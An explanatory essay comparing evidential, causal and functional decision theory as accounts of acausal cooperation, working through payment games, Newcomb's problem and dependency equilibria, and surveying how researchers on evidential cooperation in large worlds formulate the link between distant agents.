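# Evidential and functional accounts of acausal cooperation: why many researchers work with the evidential one

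## What do evidential and functional decision theory say when two agents decide alike?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who neither affect each other nor communicate. The usual example is a pair of identical computer programs in sealed rooms, which can't exchange messages but always do the same thing. If each can help the other by giving up a little, each seems to have a reason to help that doesn't depend on reputation, reward or threat. Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than fifty years. Some researchers now extend the reasoning to distant agents in a very large universe, a proposal called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

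Whether the reason is a good one is a question for decision theory, the study of which choice is rational given what an agent believes and wants. The three competing theories are evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). FDT comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) briefly contrasts the three. An EDT agent picks "the most auspicious action", the one it would be the best news to learn of. A CDT agent picks the action with the best effects. An FDT agent picks the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across every instance of that algorithm. When two agents decide alike, EDT and FDT usually both recommend cooperation and CDT does not.

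### Credences and expected utility

An agent's credence function assigns probabilities to propositions, including propositions about her own actions. An agent who is undecided about paying may give credence 0.5 to "I will pay". Her conditional credence in B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability she gives to B on the supposition that A is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so it is defined only when P(A) is above zero. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

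The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an exam to show why it matters which probabilities go into that average. A student notices that, whether she passes or fails, she would rather have had fun than studied, so not studying looks better. But she wrongly treats the result as independent of her choice. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Let passing have utility 5 with fun and 1 without, and failing have utility −2 with fun and −8 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

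Studying both causes passing and is evidence of it, so the example cannot separate causation from evidence. EDT and CDT start to disagree when a choice is evidence about something it does not influence. According to the textbook, each camp then accuses the other of a mistake like the student's. Evidential theorists object that causal theorists use probabilities that ignore what a choice indicates. Causal theorists reply that indicating an outcome is different from causing it, and that rational choice is about causing good outcomes.

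### The three rules

Soares and Levinstein (2017) write the three rules in matching notation in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In each formula below, a is an action, s is a possible state of the world, u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that a and s produce, and the sum runs over all states. The agent takes the action with the highest sum.

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

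FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

The only probabilities in the evidential formula are ordinary conditional credences. The agent supposes that she takes the action, updates all her beliefs about the world on that supposition, and works out the expected value.

The causal formula uses the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and requires both the credence function and a graph G whose arrows show what influences what. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the variable Act to that action, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves every other probability unchanged. The calculation therefore excludes whatever the action would have indicated about its own causes or about distant events.

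Soares and Levinstein's slogan for FDT is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." FDT keeps Pearl's operation but applies it to a variable that stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on her credences P and her graph G. Her graph must now show logical as well as physical influence, with arrows from this output to every place where something runs or models the procedure.

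In most of life, causal, evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same action. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that the formulas agree whenever an agent's action causes everything that correlates with it. They present all three theories as versions of expected utility theory that differ only in how an agent should represent the world and how she should use that representation to construct the hypothetical scenario in which she takes a given action. The theories can disagree only when something correlates with the action but does not result from it, and a case with another agent who thinks the same way is about the simplest example.

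### One dollar for three

Lukas Finnveden's essay *Asymmetric ECL* uses a small game between two agents, Alice and Bob. Each can pay $1 to give the other $3. Suppose they choose without any contact, each cares only about their own money, and they know they reason in similar ways. If both pay, each ends up $2 ahead. If both refuse, nobody gains or loses. If only one pays, the payer loses $1 and the other gains $3. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both pay than if both refuse.

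If Alice is a CDT agent, her credence q that Bob pays is the same whether she imagines paying or refusing, because her action has no effect on his. Paying brings her 3q − 1 dollars on average and refusing brings her 3q. Refusing is better by $1 whatever q is, so she refuses. If Bob follows the same rule, he also refuses, and both get nothing.

As an EDT agent, Alice needs two credences instead of the one used in the causal calculation. Suppose her credence that Bob pays is 0.9 conditional on her paying and 0.2 conditional on her refusing. Paying is then worth 0.9 × $3 − $1 = $1.70, and refusing is worth 0.2 × $3 = $0.60. She pays because, by her credences, paying is worth $1.10 more.

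What drives this result is the gap between the two conditional credences. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, gives the gap a symbol. Applied to this game,

d(B | A) = P(Bob pays | Alice pays) − P(Bob pays | Alice refuses),

with both probabilities taken from Alice's credence function. This is her perceived influence on Bob, and in the example it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Subtracting the value of refusing from the value of paying leaves 3 × d(B | A) − 1, so an EDT agent pays exactly when d(B | A) exceeds 1/3. More generally, if helping costs c and gives the other agent b, the threshold is c/b. Finnveden's own figure for Alice and Bob is a perceived influence of 50 percentage points, from which each expects to gain 50 cents. In another of his examples $1 buys the other agent $10, and the threshold falls to one in ten.

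Alice's decision depends on how much more likely Bob is to pay if she pays than if she doesn't, not on how likely he is to pay overall. Conditional credences of 0.75 and 0.05 would give her the same gain of $1.10 as 0.9 and 0.2 do. If she is 95% sure that Bob will pay whether or not she does, then d(B | A) is zero and she keeps her dollar. Evidential cooperation therefore differs from returning an expected kindness, since even certainty that Bob will pay gives Alice no reason to pay.

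The same arithmetic applies to the classic form of the dilemma. In the textbook's version, you are one of two prisoners, and your credence is 0.8 that your partner will do whatever you do. If both confess, each gets five years; if both stay silent, each gets one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight. Your expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if you confess and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you stay silent. An EDT agent therefore stays silent, while a CDT agent confesses because confessing shortens the sentence whatever the partner does.

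Now suppose that Alice follows FDT, and that she and Bob run the same decision procedure on the same inputs. She compares two scenarios. In one, the procedure outputs "pay", so both pay and she gains $2. In the other, it outputs "refuse", so both refuse and she gains nothing. She pays because she gains more in the first scenario. She doesn't consider outcomes in which only one of them pays, because the same procedure cannot give different outputs for the same inputs.

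| Rule Alice follows | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, credence q that Bob pays | 3q − 1 dollars | 3q dollars | refuse |
| EDT, conditional credences 0.9 and 0.2 | $1.70 | $0.60 | pay |
| FDT, same procedure as Bob | $2.00 | $0.00 | pay |

The last two rows differ because of what Alice believes about Bob, not because of the decision rules. An EDT agent who is certain that Bob is her exact copy has conditional credences of 1 and 0, so she also arrives at $2 and $0. Even then, the two agents would give different reasons. The EDT agent would say that her paying is evidence that Bob pays, while the FDT agent would say that she is settling the output of a procedure that also produces Bob's action.

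In practice, an EDT agent can decide from the numbers 0.9 and 0.2 alone, while an FDT agent must also know where they come from. If they reflect a shared procedure that sometimes misfires, the FDT agent uses them much as the EDT agent does. If they reflect a statistical pattern with no shared procedure behind it, she ignores them and keeps her dollar.

### Newcomb's problem

Evidential and functional decision theory also agree on the action but disagree about the reason in Newcomb's problem, the most famous puzzle in the field. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the predictor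 expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

A CDT agent takes both boxes, since the contents can no longer change and the second box adds $1,000 either way. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box. She expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking only that box, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on taking both. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure in the EDT agent's case, but give the correct $990,000 in the FDT agent's.) An FDT agent also takes only the opaque box, based on the same two figures.

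The EDT agent reasons that people who take one box tend to be people for whom the predictor left a million, so finding that she takes one box would be good news. The FDT agent reasons that to predict her well, the predictor must have something like an accurate model of her decision procedure, and if the procedure outputs "one box", the model will have done so too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as having a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar comparison in 1979, when he argued that a prisoner's dilemma against one's psychological twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's role.

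### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that the FDT agent relies on subjunctive dependence. By their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Alice's choice and Bob's therefore each depend on the function they both compute and not, strictly speaking, on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether such functions exist as objects in their own right, and say that they speak of them only to simplify the exposition.

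Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. Most calculators on Earth share some history, which could explain the match, so Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Their displays would still match, despite having no shared history. If one calculator occasionally fails, a working one is still good evidence of what it displays, though weaker than if neither made errors.

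Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows would write something different if the calculator showed something different. A similarity that is only a coincidence is not dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would not change the color of the Tokyo one.

Two choices are evidentially dependent, by a given agent's credences, when one is evidence about the other. A small change to the last example shows how this differs from subjunctive dependence. Suppose the two calculators came from a factory that paints each year's whole production one colour. For anyone who knew this, learning that the Paris calculator is pink would be good evidence that the Tokyo one is pink, so the colours would be evidentially dependent. They would still not be subjunctively dependent, because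 repainting one calculator would not change the other's colour, and neither colour is the result of a computation that the two machines share.

An FDT agent considers, for each of her options, what would follow if her procedure output that option. The procedure in fact outputs only one of them, so for the rest she must reason about what would be true if a mathematical or computational fact were different. Such claims are called logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason with them.

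### Two further ideas

An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. She follows the policy that looks best by the credences she held before observing anything, rather than choosing the action that looks best given what she has observed. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory along these lines in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The idea is compatible with both EDT and FDT, since Finnveden describes an updateless EDT agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies.

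Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out, such as the sum of 6288 and 1048 before adding them, or the truth of an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. An agent who is still deliberating is logically uncertain about the output of her own decision procedure. That output follows from the procedure and its inputs, but she does not know it until she finishes deliberating.

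### Which links should count?

Exact copies have both kinds of link, and citing either one leads to the same action. Most agents who might cooperate at a distance are not exact copies, and their choices may be correlated for a mixture of reasons, such as partly shared reasoning, common origins and similar temperaments. All of these matter to an EDT agent to the extent that they change her conditional credences. Soares and Levinstein regard that as EDT's central fault, because it lets spurious correlations guide action. They think CDT has the opposite fault of dismissing correlations as spurious when they should guide action. Their remedy, FDT, requires an agent to say which correlations rest on a shared computation, whereas EDT requires only that she have credences.

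## Which decision theory do researchers on acausal cooperation use, and what reasons do they give?

Most published work on ECL treats the link between distant agents as evidential. The researchers are less committed to EDT than this suggests, since several say that FDT would support the same cooperation and some decline to choose between the two. They are also a very small group. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), a reading list that this research organisation has kept extending, now has 23 entries and names eight authors. Lukas Finnveden and Caspar Oesterheld account for 14 of the entries. There is no survey of these researchers' views on decision theory, so any claim about their preferences is based on a few texts.

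### The argument for ECL

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without contacting each other. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own money, and D leaves her $5 better off whatever the others do. Yet each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

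The letter adds that the players think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. A player who believes this should expect more Cs from the others if she answers C herself. Suppose her perceived influence on each of them is d. By answering C, she gives up $5 and gains an expected 19 × $2 × d, so C is better if d exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. Her influence on each player can be small because the gains add up across all 19.

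Oesterheld argues that we are in much the same position towards agents we will never meet:

1. The universe is probably vast. He uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that implies enough space for very many agents, including a single universe that is spatially infinite.
2. Some of those agents make decisions much as we do but want different things. If they all shared our values, we would have nothing to trade.
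3. Some of them care about what happens in distant places, and agents can often promote each other's values at little cost to their own.
4. We cannot affect what they do, but our choice is evidence about theirs.
5. We should therefore help other agents' values whenever the benefit to them is much larger than the cost to us, because our doing so makes it more likely that they do the same.

His example for the third step is an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can achieve 1 more unit of what she wants, or produce 100 units for agents elsewhere who also value art, science or happy lives. Far away, an agent who cares about art lives in a world already full of art, but also full of suffering that this second agent could easily relieve. Both agents get more of what they value if each helps the other.

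The agent we help doesn't have to be able to help us in return. Helping her is evidence that other agents, who are in the same position toward us as we are toward her, will help us. No one has to check what the others did, either. When a reader raised this issue in a comment on the *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld replied that a player facing her own copy doesn't need to see the copy's move either. It is enough to know beforehand that the copy reasons similarly.

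Few distant agents will be close copies of us, so the correlations are presumably weak. Oesterheld answers that there are a great many agents. If 99.99% of them don't correlate with us at all but a billion do, and our cooperating makes each of those one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

Numbers alone don't settle the matter, though. Agents who share our values may be numerous too, and if we compromise, that is evidence that they also compromise, which costs us something each time. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, builds this into his account of the gains from trade. He assumes that the value an agent gets from different regions simply adds up. When there are very many agents, what she does in her own region hardly counts, and a compromise benefits her when

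(share of agents with other values) × (what she gains from each of them compromising)

is greater than

(share of agents with her values) × (what she loses from each of them compromising).

The shares come from her own beliefs about the other agents. If she thinks that 80% share her values and that she loses 1 unit for each of them that compromises, then she gains overall only if each of the remaining 20% brings her more than 4 units. If she is certain that everyone shares her values, no trade is possible.

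Other evidence can also remove the evidential link. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting the players' answers tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. She can now infer almost nothing about their answers from her own, so she loses her reason to cooperate. Oesterheld thinks that an agent who had committed herself before hearing the news should still cooperate. He applies the argument to distant agents because on Earth we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the argument gives humans much guidance even when it is applied to distant agents.

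### The change of name

Oesterheld called the idea "multiverse-wide superrationality", or MSR. "Superrationality" is Hofstadter's word for cooperation between people who know that they reason alike. The "super" means inclusive, as in "superorganism", rather than exceptionally rational. In the Center's list, the old name appears in titles from 2017 and 2018, and the new name, "evidential cooperation in large worlds", first appears in titles from 2023. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats the two as names for one idea.

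Using the new name doesn't commit an author to EDT, even though it contains the word "evidential". Treutlein uses it, and on the first page of his introduction he lists FDT among the theories that recommend this kind of cooperation.

### Who uses which formulation

Oesterheld does reject CDT. He considers an agent who learns that she will be copied tonight and will play Hofstadter's game against the copies tomorrow. Even a CDT agent has reason to commit herself now to answering C, since what she does today still affects what the copies will do. But agents in distant parts of the universe are not copied from her future self, so her commitment doesn't cause their choices, and CDT gives her no reason to help them. (He makes a partial exception for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.)

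He takes what he calls an "impartial stance" on what should replace CDT. He lists EDT, FDT, updateless decision theory and several others, and says that superrationality works in most of them. He also put "FDT/UDT/EDT/..." in brackets in the title of his invitation to comment, without favoring any of them.

His working definitions still lean towards the evidential side. In a footnote he says that correlation between decisions makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. Seeing one agent cooperate raises our credence that a similar agent does. But if two similar agents each made the same choice every time, a record of their choices would show no correlation, because neither choice would vary. He also uses EDT's terms to explain why the postal worker's news matters, comparing the expected number of cooperators conditional on each answer. Elsewhere, however, he suggests a view of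 the correlation that a defender of FDT could accept without changes: it is logical, in that if one instance of an algorithm cooperates, that implies that every other instance does too.

Treutlein says that EDT, FDT and some variants of CDT all tell two programs with identical code to cooperate. His model nevertheless uses conditional probabilities. He borrows a solution concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in which each player's action has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. He says this concept suits the reasoning ECL requires because it allows the players' actions to depend on one another. He adds that he has not examined other concepts in the literature with similar properties. This is a reason for choosing a modelling tool, and it doesn't count against FDT. Treutlein also cites Spohn, among others, for a variant of CDT.

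Finnveden relies on EDT most heavily of these authors. In his essay on when EDT agents seek evidence, he examines what EDT agents would do and calculates an agent's influence on others from her own prior. He doesn't argue there that EDT is better than FDT. He considers only priors in which decisions correlate solely because the agents think they might be following similar algorithms, and he warns that his results would probably fail for priors with "unjustified correlations". An FDT agent would want much the same restriction, so in practice his agents are closer to FDT than the label "EDT" suggests.

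Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, who wrote two introductions to ECL in 2024, do not favour any one decision theory. They consider it enough that the rival theories all arguably recommend cooperating with a near-copy. Their term "acausal influence" covers both the evidential and the logical reading. They note that FDT lacks a clear formalisation, which makes it hard to say whether its logical connection extends from exact copies to near-copies. They illustrate how to measure influence with the evidential version, which is the change in the probability that the other agent cooperates when you condition on your own choice.

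Wei Dai states the most explicit preference, though he was writing about decision theory in general and not about ECL. In his updateless theory, he interprets "I make this decision" as the logical statement that a certain piece of source code outputs a certain policy. The agent is logically uncertain what the code will output and conditions on each possible policy in the ordinary way, whereas an agent following FDT would intervene on a node in a graph.

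Wei Dai finds conditioning simpler and more elegant, and knows of no compelling argument for the causal-graph style. He also gives a personal reason, which is that he originally specified his theory in the evidential way, and people would have wondered what had changed his mind if he had put his name to a paper on the causal style. He concedes that the evidential version has unresolved problems and is glad for others to explore the alternative, though he isn't convinced it will solve them. Nate Soares, one of FDT's two originators, remembers this disagreement as a reason Wei Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

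The glossary in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* defines FDT as an umbrella term for approaches resembling Wei Dai's, so his approach should not be classed simply as EDT. Soares says he tried to make the paper's formal definition general enough to include conditioning under logical uncertainty, though the paper did not emphasize this. So Wei Dai and Soares disagree partly about how to work out a theory whose main features they both accept.

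*Operationalizing FDT* tries to make FDT precise, though its author is "very uncertain" whether their own intuitions are evidential or based on logical causation. The essay compares several ways an agent can suppose that her algorithm has a given output. One is to cut the links that lead into that output in her graph, as Pearl's operation does. Another is to keep those links and condition on the output, which makes the theory a variant of EDT. The author leaves the choice open but thinks keeping the links is more likely to produce behaviour like ECL. This is plausibly because agents who are merely similar to us are connected to us through whatever shaped both our reasoning and theirs, and cutting the links removes that connection.

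The same essay treats CDT's failure to recommend ECL as an objection to CDT, but a weaker one than its defection against an exact copy. The objection is convincing only to people who already find ECL compelling, and the author can imagine rejecting ECL on reflection.

| Author | Formulation of the link | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | correlation between decisions, neutral among non-causal theories | cooperation works in most of them |
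| Treutlein | conditional probabilities | suits the reasoning that ECL requires |
| Finnveden | EDT, using the agent's own prior | none given against FDT |
| Nguyen and Aldred | neutral, with an evidential measure as the example | the rival theories all arguably recommend cooperating with a near-copy |
| Wei Dai | conditioning under logical uncertainty | simpler, and no compelling case for causal graphs |
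| *Operationalizing FDT* | logical causal graph, possibly with conditioning | undecided |

### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Only Wei Dai argues for the evidential style over the causal-graph style, and he does so briefly. Readers have to infer the others' preferences from how they set up their models, and they may have chosen those setups just because conditional probabilities are familiar and easy to calculate with. These researchers also read and talk to each other. For example, Treutlein and Oesterheld have written together, and *Operationalizing FDT* thanks Finnveden, Nguyen and Soares. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

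Oesterheld cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. The survey is some evidence that non-causal theories are unpopular in the profession, but it can't show whether philosophers prefer EDT or FDT, because both theories imply taking one box.

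The case for the evidential formulation has three main parts:

- An agent's own credences are enough to define evidential dependence, whether the other agent is an exact copy or only somewhat similar.
- An agent who learns by Bayesian updating already works with the conditional credences that EDT needs.
- EDT avoids logical counterfactuals, whereas Soares and Levinstein accept that a full specification of FDT requires a theory of them, and of algorithmic similarity as well.

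Of these arguments, the trouble with logical counterfactuals is closest to what the researchers themselves say, since Wei Dai's preference for conditioning and Nguyen and Aldred's remark both point towards it. Oesterheld says in a footnote that the correlations are a matter of belief, which is half of the argument from credences, but he doesn't say that this favours EDT. The argument from learning is an inference from models like Finnveden's, in which agents start with a prior and condition on what they find out.

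## Can evidential dependence be defined from an agent's credences alone?

Evidential dependence can be defined from an agent's credences alone for any action she thinks she might take. Her credences determine how strongly the action is evidence for anything else, and EDT uses no other relation between her choice and the world. Actions she is certain she won't take are a problem, because a credence conditional on something with probability zero is undefined.

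### The definability argument

The argument has three premises:

1. To evaluate an action a, EDT uses only the utility of each possible outcome and the conditional credence P(s | a) in each state s.
2. P(s | a) is the ratio of two ordinary credences, P(s and a) and P(a).
3. A credence function that covers the agent's own actions as well as the state of the world contains both of these.

Such a credence function therefore fixes every conditional credence that EDT uses, without any further relation of causal or logical influence.

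Take Alice and Bob again, who can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Everything that Alice believes about the two choices fits into four numbers, which might be these:

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Alice refuses | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, so Alice is undecided. Her credence that Bob pays is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 given that she pays, and 0.10/0.5 = 0.2 given that she refuses. These are the figures that made paying worth $1.10 more to an EDT agent. Bob doesn't have to be a copy of Alice, or a computer program, for the calculation to work.

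*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this among EDT's advantages over CDT, because probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas many philosophers find causal influence obscure. Bertrand Russell even wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. The textbook also argues from an axiom about utility named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. According to this axiom, the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each of them conditional on the proposition. If the proposition is "I take this action", that average is what EDT calls the action's expected utility. An EDT agent therefore does whatever she would find most desirable to do, while a defender of CDT has to say that rational agents sometimes choose the less desirable of two actions.

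Evidential dependence is well defined once Alice has her four credences, whether or not they are reasonable. She might have them because she and Bob learned to reason from the same teacher, or because she is superstitious about people called Bob, and d(B | A) would be 0.7 in both cases.

### Evidence about a correlation

Finnveden's general definition of perceived influence allows for more than two actions. If A can choose x or y, and x′ is the action of B's that corresponds to x, then

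d_A(B chooses x′ | A chooses x) = P_A(B chooses x′ | A chooses x) − P_A(B chooses x′ | A chooses y).

The subscript A is needed because B's influence on A depends on B's credences and may be a different number. Finnveden shortens the expression to d(B | A) when each of A's actions has an obvious counterpart among B's and the difference is the same for every such pair. The difference is always the same when each agent has only two actions. If Alice's credence that Bob pays is 0.7 higher given that she pays than given that she refuses, then her credence that he refuses is 0.7 higher given that she refuses. Finnveden takes d(B | A) to lie between 0 and 1, although the formula gives a negative number for an agent who expects Bob to do the opposite of what she does.

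Since d(B | A) consists of conditional credences, an agent can learn about it as she learns about anything else. Finnveden imagines that Alice can press a button to learn whether a certain proposition is true. If it is true, Bob does whatever she does, and if it is false, his choice is independent of hers. Her credence in the proposition is one half.

Alice's prior fits his description if, for example, she gives credence 1/4 to "true, and both pay", 1/4 to "true, and both refuse", and 1/8 to each of the four combinations of choices in which the proposition is false. Before she presses the button, her credence that Bob pays is 3/4 if she pays and 1/4 if she refuses, so d(B | A) is 1/2. If the button shows "true", she discards the four "false" entries and rescales the others, and d(B | A) becomes 1. If it shows "false", d(B | A) becomes 0. This is ordinary Bayesian updating on a prior that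 already included the information about the correlation.

Such information can be worth paying for. In another of Finnveden's cases, a button reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is 0.5 or 0.1, and Bob has the same beliefs and the same button. Alice should pay Bob only if her influence exceeds 1/3. If she considers the two results equally likely, her influence before pressing is their average, 0.3, and paying Bob without pressing the button would lose her 10 cents on average. Pressing it and paying Bob only if it shows 0.5 gains her 25 cents on average, minus the price of the button. Finnveden shows that in symmetrical cases like this one, where the result could change her decision, a cheap enough button is always worth pressing.

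In Finnveden's simpler case, such a button reveals a fact about Bob, such as whether he uses an algorithm like Alice's. But Alice might already know everything she will ever know about both algorithms and still not know which conditional credences that knowledge supports. The button would then reveal what she would conclude on reflection. Her prior has the same structure in this case, but her uncertainty is now logical or even philosophical. Finnveden expects anyone who looks into it closely to find strange problems, because Bayesian methods don't handle logical uncertainty well. His definition explains how to get from credences to d(B | A), but not how to get the credences from two pieces of source code.

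### Dependency equilibria

An exact definition also makes it possible to include dependence in game theory. The standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' and the players choose independently. In the game between Alice and Bob, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to refuse. A correlated equilibrium allows the players' actions to be correlated, but still requires that no player could gain by deviating while the others' behaviour stays the same. Treutlein rejects both concepts as models of ECL, because neither treats a deviation as evidence about what the others do.

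Instead, he borrows Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a joint probability distribution over all players' actions in which every action with positive probability has the highest conditional expected utility for the player who takes it. Spohn introduced the concept in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational (*Dependency equilibria*, 2024).

Treutlein interprets the distribution as the players' credences rather than as a randomising device. Players in different parts of the universe who each rolled dice would choose independently, whereas ECL depends on beliefs that connect their choices. He also assumes that all players share one distribution, and admits that this is too restrictive unless something, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, makes their beliefs converge.

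The definition has to compare the actions that players take with those they don't, and the latter have probability zero. Treutlein's formal version therefore uses limits. A distribution s is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions s₁, s₂, s₃, … such that

- the sequence converges to s,
- every distribution in the sequence gives every action a positive probability, and
- for each player and each action that has positive probability under s, the limit of its conditional expected utility is at least as high as that of any other action.

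Let the nth distribution put probability 1 − 1/n on "both pay" and 1/n on "both refuse", so for n = 1,000 the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. For every n from 2 onwards, Bob is certain to pay conditional on Alice paying, and certain to refuse conditional on her refusing. Paying is therefore worth $2 to her and refusing $0, and the same is true for Bob. The sequence converges to certainty that both pay, so "both pay" is a dependency equilibrium.

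Dependency equilibria don't allow cooperation in every game. Treutlein describes a game between players of two types, each type with its own values. A player who cooperates produces 2 units of value for every player, including herself. A player who defects produces 3 units for herself and for each player of her own type, but nothing for the rest. Each player knows only her own type and thinks that any other player is equally likely to be of either type. Treutlein restricts himself to distributions in which players of the same type act alike. With two players, each gets 2 + 2 = 4 units if both cooperate, and expects 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 if both defect. Cooperation is then not an equilibrium, even if the players are perfectly correlated. With ten players, the figures are 2 + 9 × 2 = 20 and 3 + 9 × 1.5 = 16.5, so universal cooperation can be one. (Treutlein's own formulas for this case give 22 and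 18, which are the values for eleven players.)

### The folk theorem and its cost

In game theory, a "folk theorem" is a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Spohn proved one for dependency equilibria in two-player games, and Treutlein extends it to any number of players who are uncertain about each other's values. An assignment of a definite action to each player is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves everyone at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium does.

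The proof constructs a suitable sequence of distributions from the better outcome, q, and the Nash equilibrium, s. In the simplest case, the nth distribution puts weight (n − 1)/n on q and 1/n on s. A player's taking an action that isn't part of q is then conclusive evidence that the other players are following s. Her best response is to follow s too, which is no better for her than q. Every player therefore does best by keeping to q. The sequence for Alice and Bob has the same form, with "both pay" as q and "both refuse" as s.

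The theorem helps anyone who wants to show that cooperation between distant agents is coherent, but it also means that the concept rules out very little. "Both refuse" remains an equilibrium in Alice and Bob's game, alongside "both pay", and there are infinitely many equilibria in between. For example, suppose both players give credence 1/3 to "both pay", 1/3 to "both refuse" and 1/6 to each of the outcomes in which only one of them pays. Alice's credence that Bob pays is then 2/3 if she pays and 1/3 if she refuses. Each action is worth $1 to her, so neither is a mistake. Neither action is a mistake under any other symmetrical distribution in which d(B | A) is exactly 1/3, either.

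Mathematicians have since studied the shape of these sets. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a substantial gap in dimension between Nash equilibria, which are usually isolated points, and dependency equilibria. It narrows the gap by allowing dependence only along the links of a graph of the players. The graph only limits which joint distributions are allowed, since its links have no direction and don't stand for causes, and someone still has to choose it. Spohn didn't claim to have a complete theory either. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) quotes his remark that computing dependency equilibria "seems to be a messy business".

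Treutlein needs a separate theory to choose among the equilibria, so he turns to bargaining theory. He suggests that players might converge without communicating on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal. He shows that this outcome is a dependency equilibrium if the players' fallback is a Nash equilibrium, but by the folk theorem, many worse outcomes are dependency equilibria too. An agent can therefore use a definition of evidential dependence to decide what to do given her conditional credences, but not to work out which cooperative outcome to expect from the others.

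### Actions the agent is certain not to take

The limits in Treutlein's definition conceal a problem for the definability argument. Suppose Alice is certain that she and Bob will both pay. Her credence that she refuses is zero, so her credence that Bob pays if she refuses would be 0/0. The sequence above supplied the missing value, but other sequences converge to the same certainty and supply a different one:

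| Sequence | nth distribution | Limiting value of paying | Limiting value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint refusals | 1 − 1/n on "both pay", 1/n on "both refuse" | $2 | $0 |
| Lone refusals | 1 − 2/n on "both pay", 1/n on "only Alice pays", 1/n on "only Bob pays" | $2 | $3 |

Alice should pay if refusals occur together, but refuse and keep the $3 if they occur singly. Her credences are the same in the limit in both cases, so they don't determine which sequence she should use. Treutlein's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, which is enough to classify "both pay" as an equilibrium but not to justify Alice's choice.

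Mathematicians who work on these equilibria disagree about how to treat the same cases. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* regards the zero denominators as a technical flaw in Spohn's definition, and *Dependency equilibria* proposes two alternative definitions. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that under one slightly stricter definition, some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria. Treutlein's short proof that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium also has a gap in these cases. It uses the Nash equilibrium itself as every member of the sequence, but his definition requires each member to give every action positive probability. "Both refuse" fails this requirement because it gives paying zero probability. The method he uses to prove the folk theorem would close the gap.

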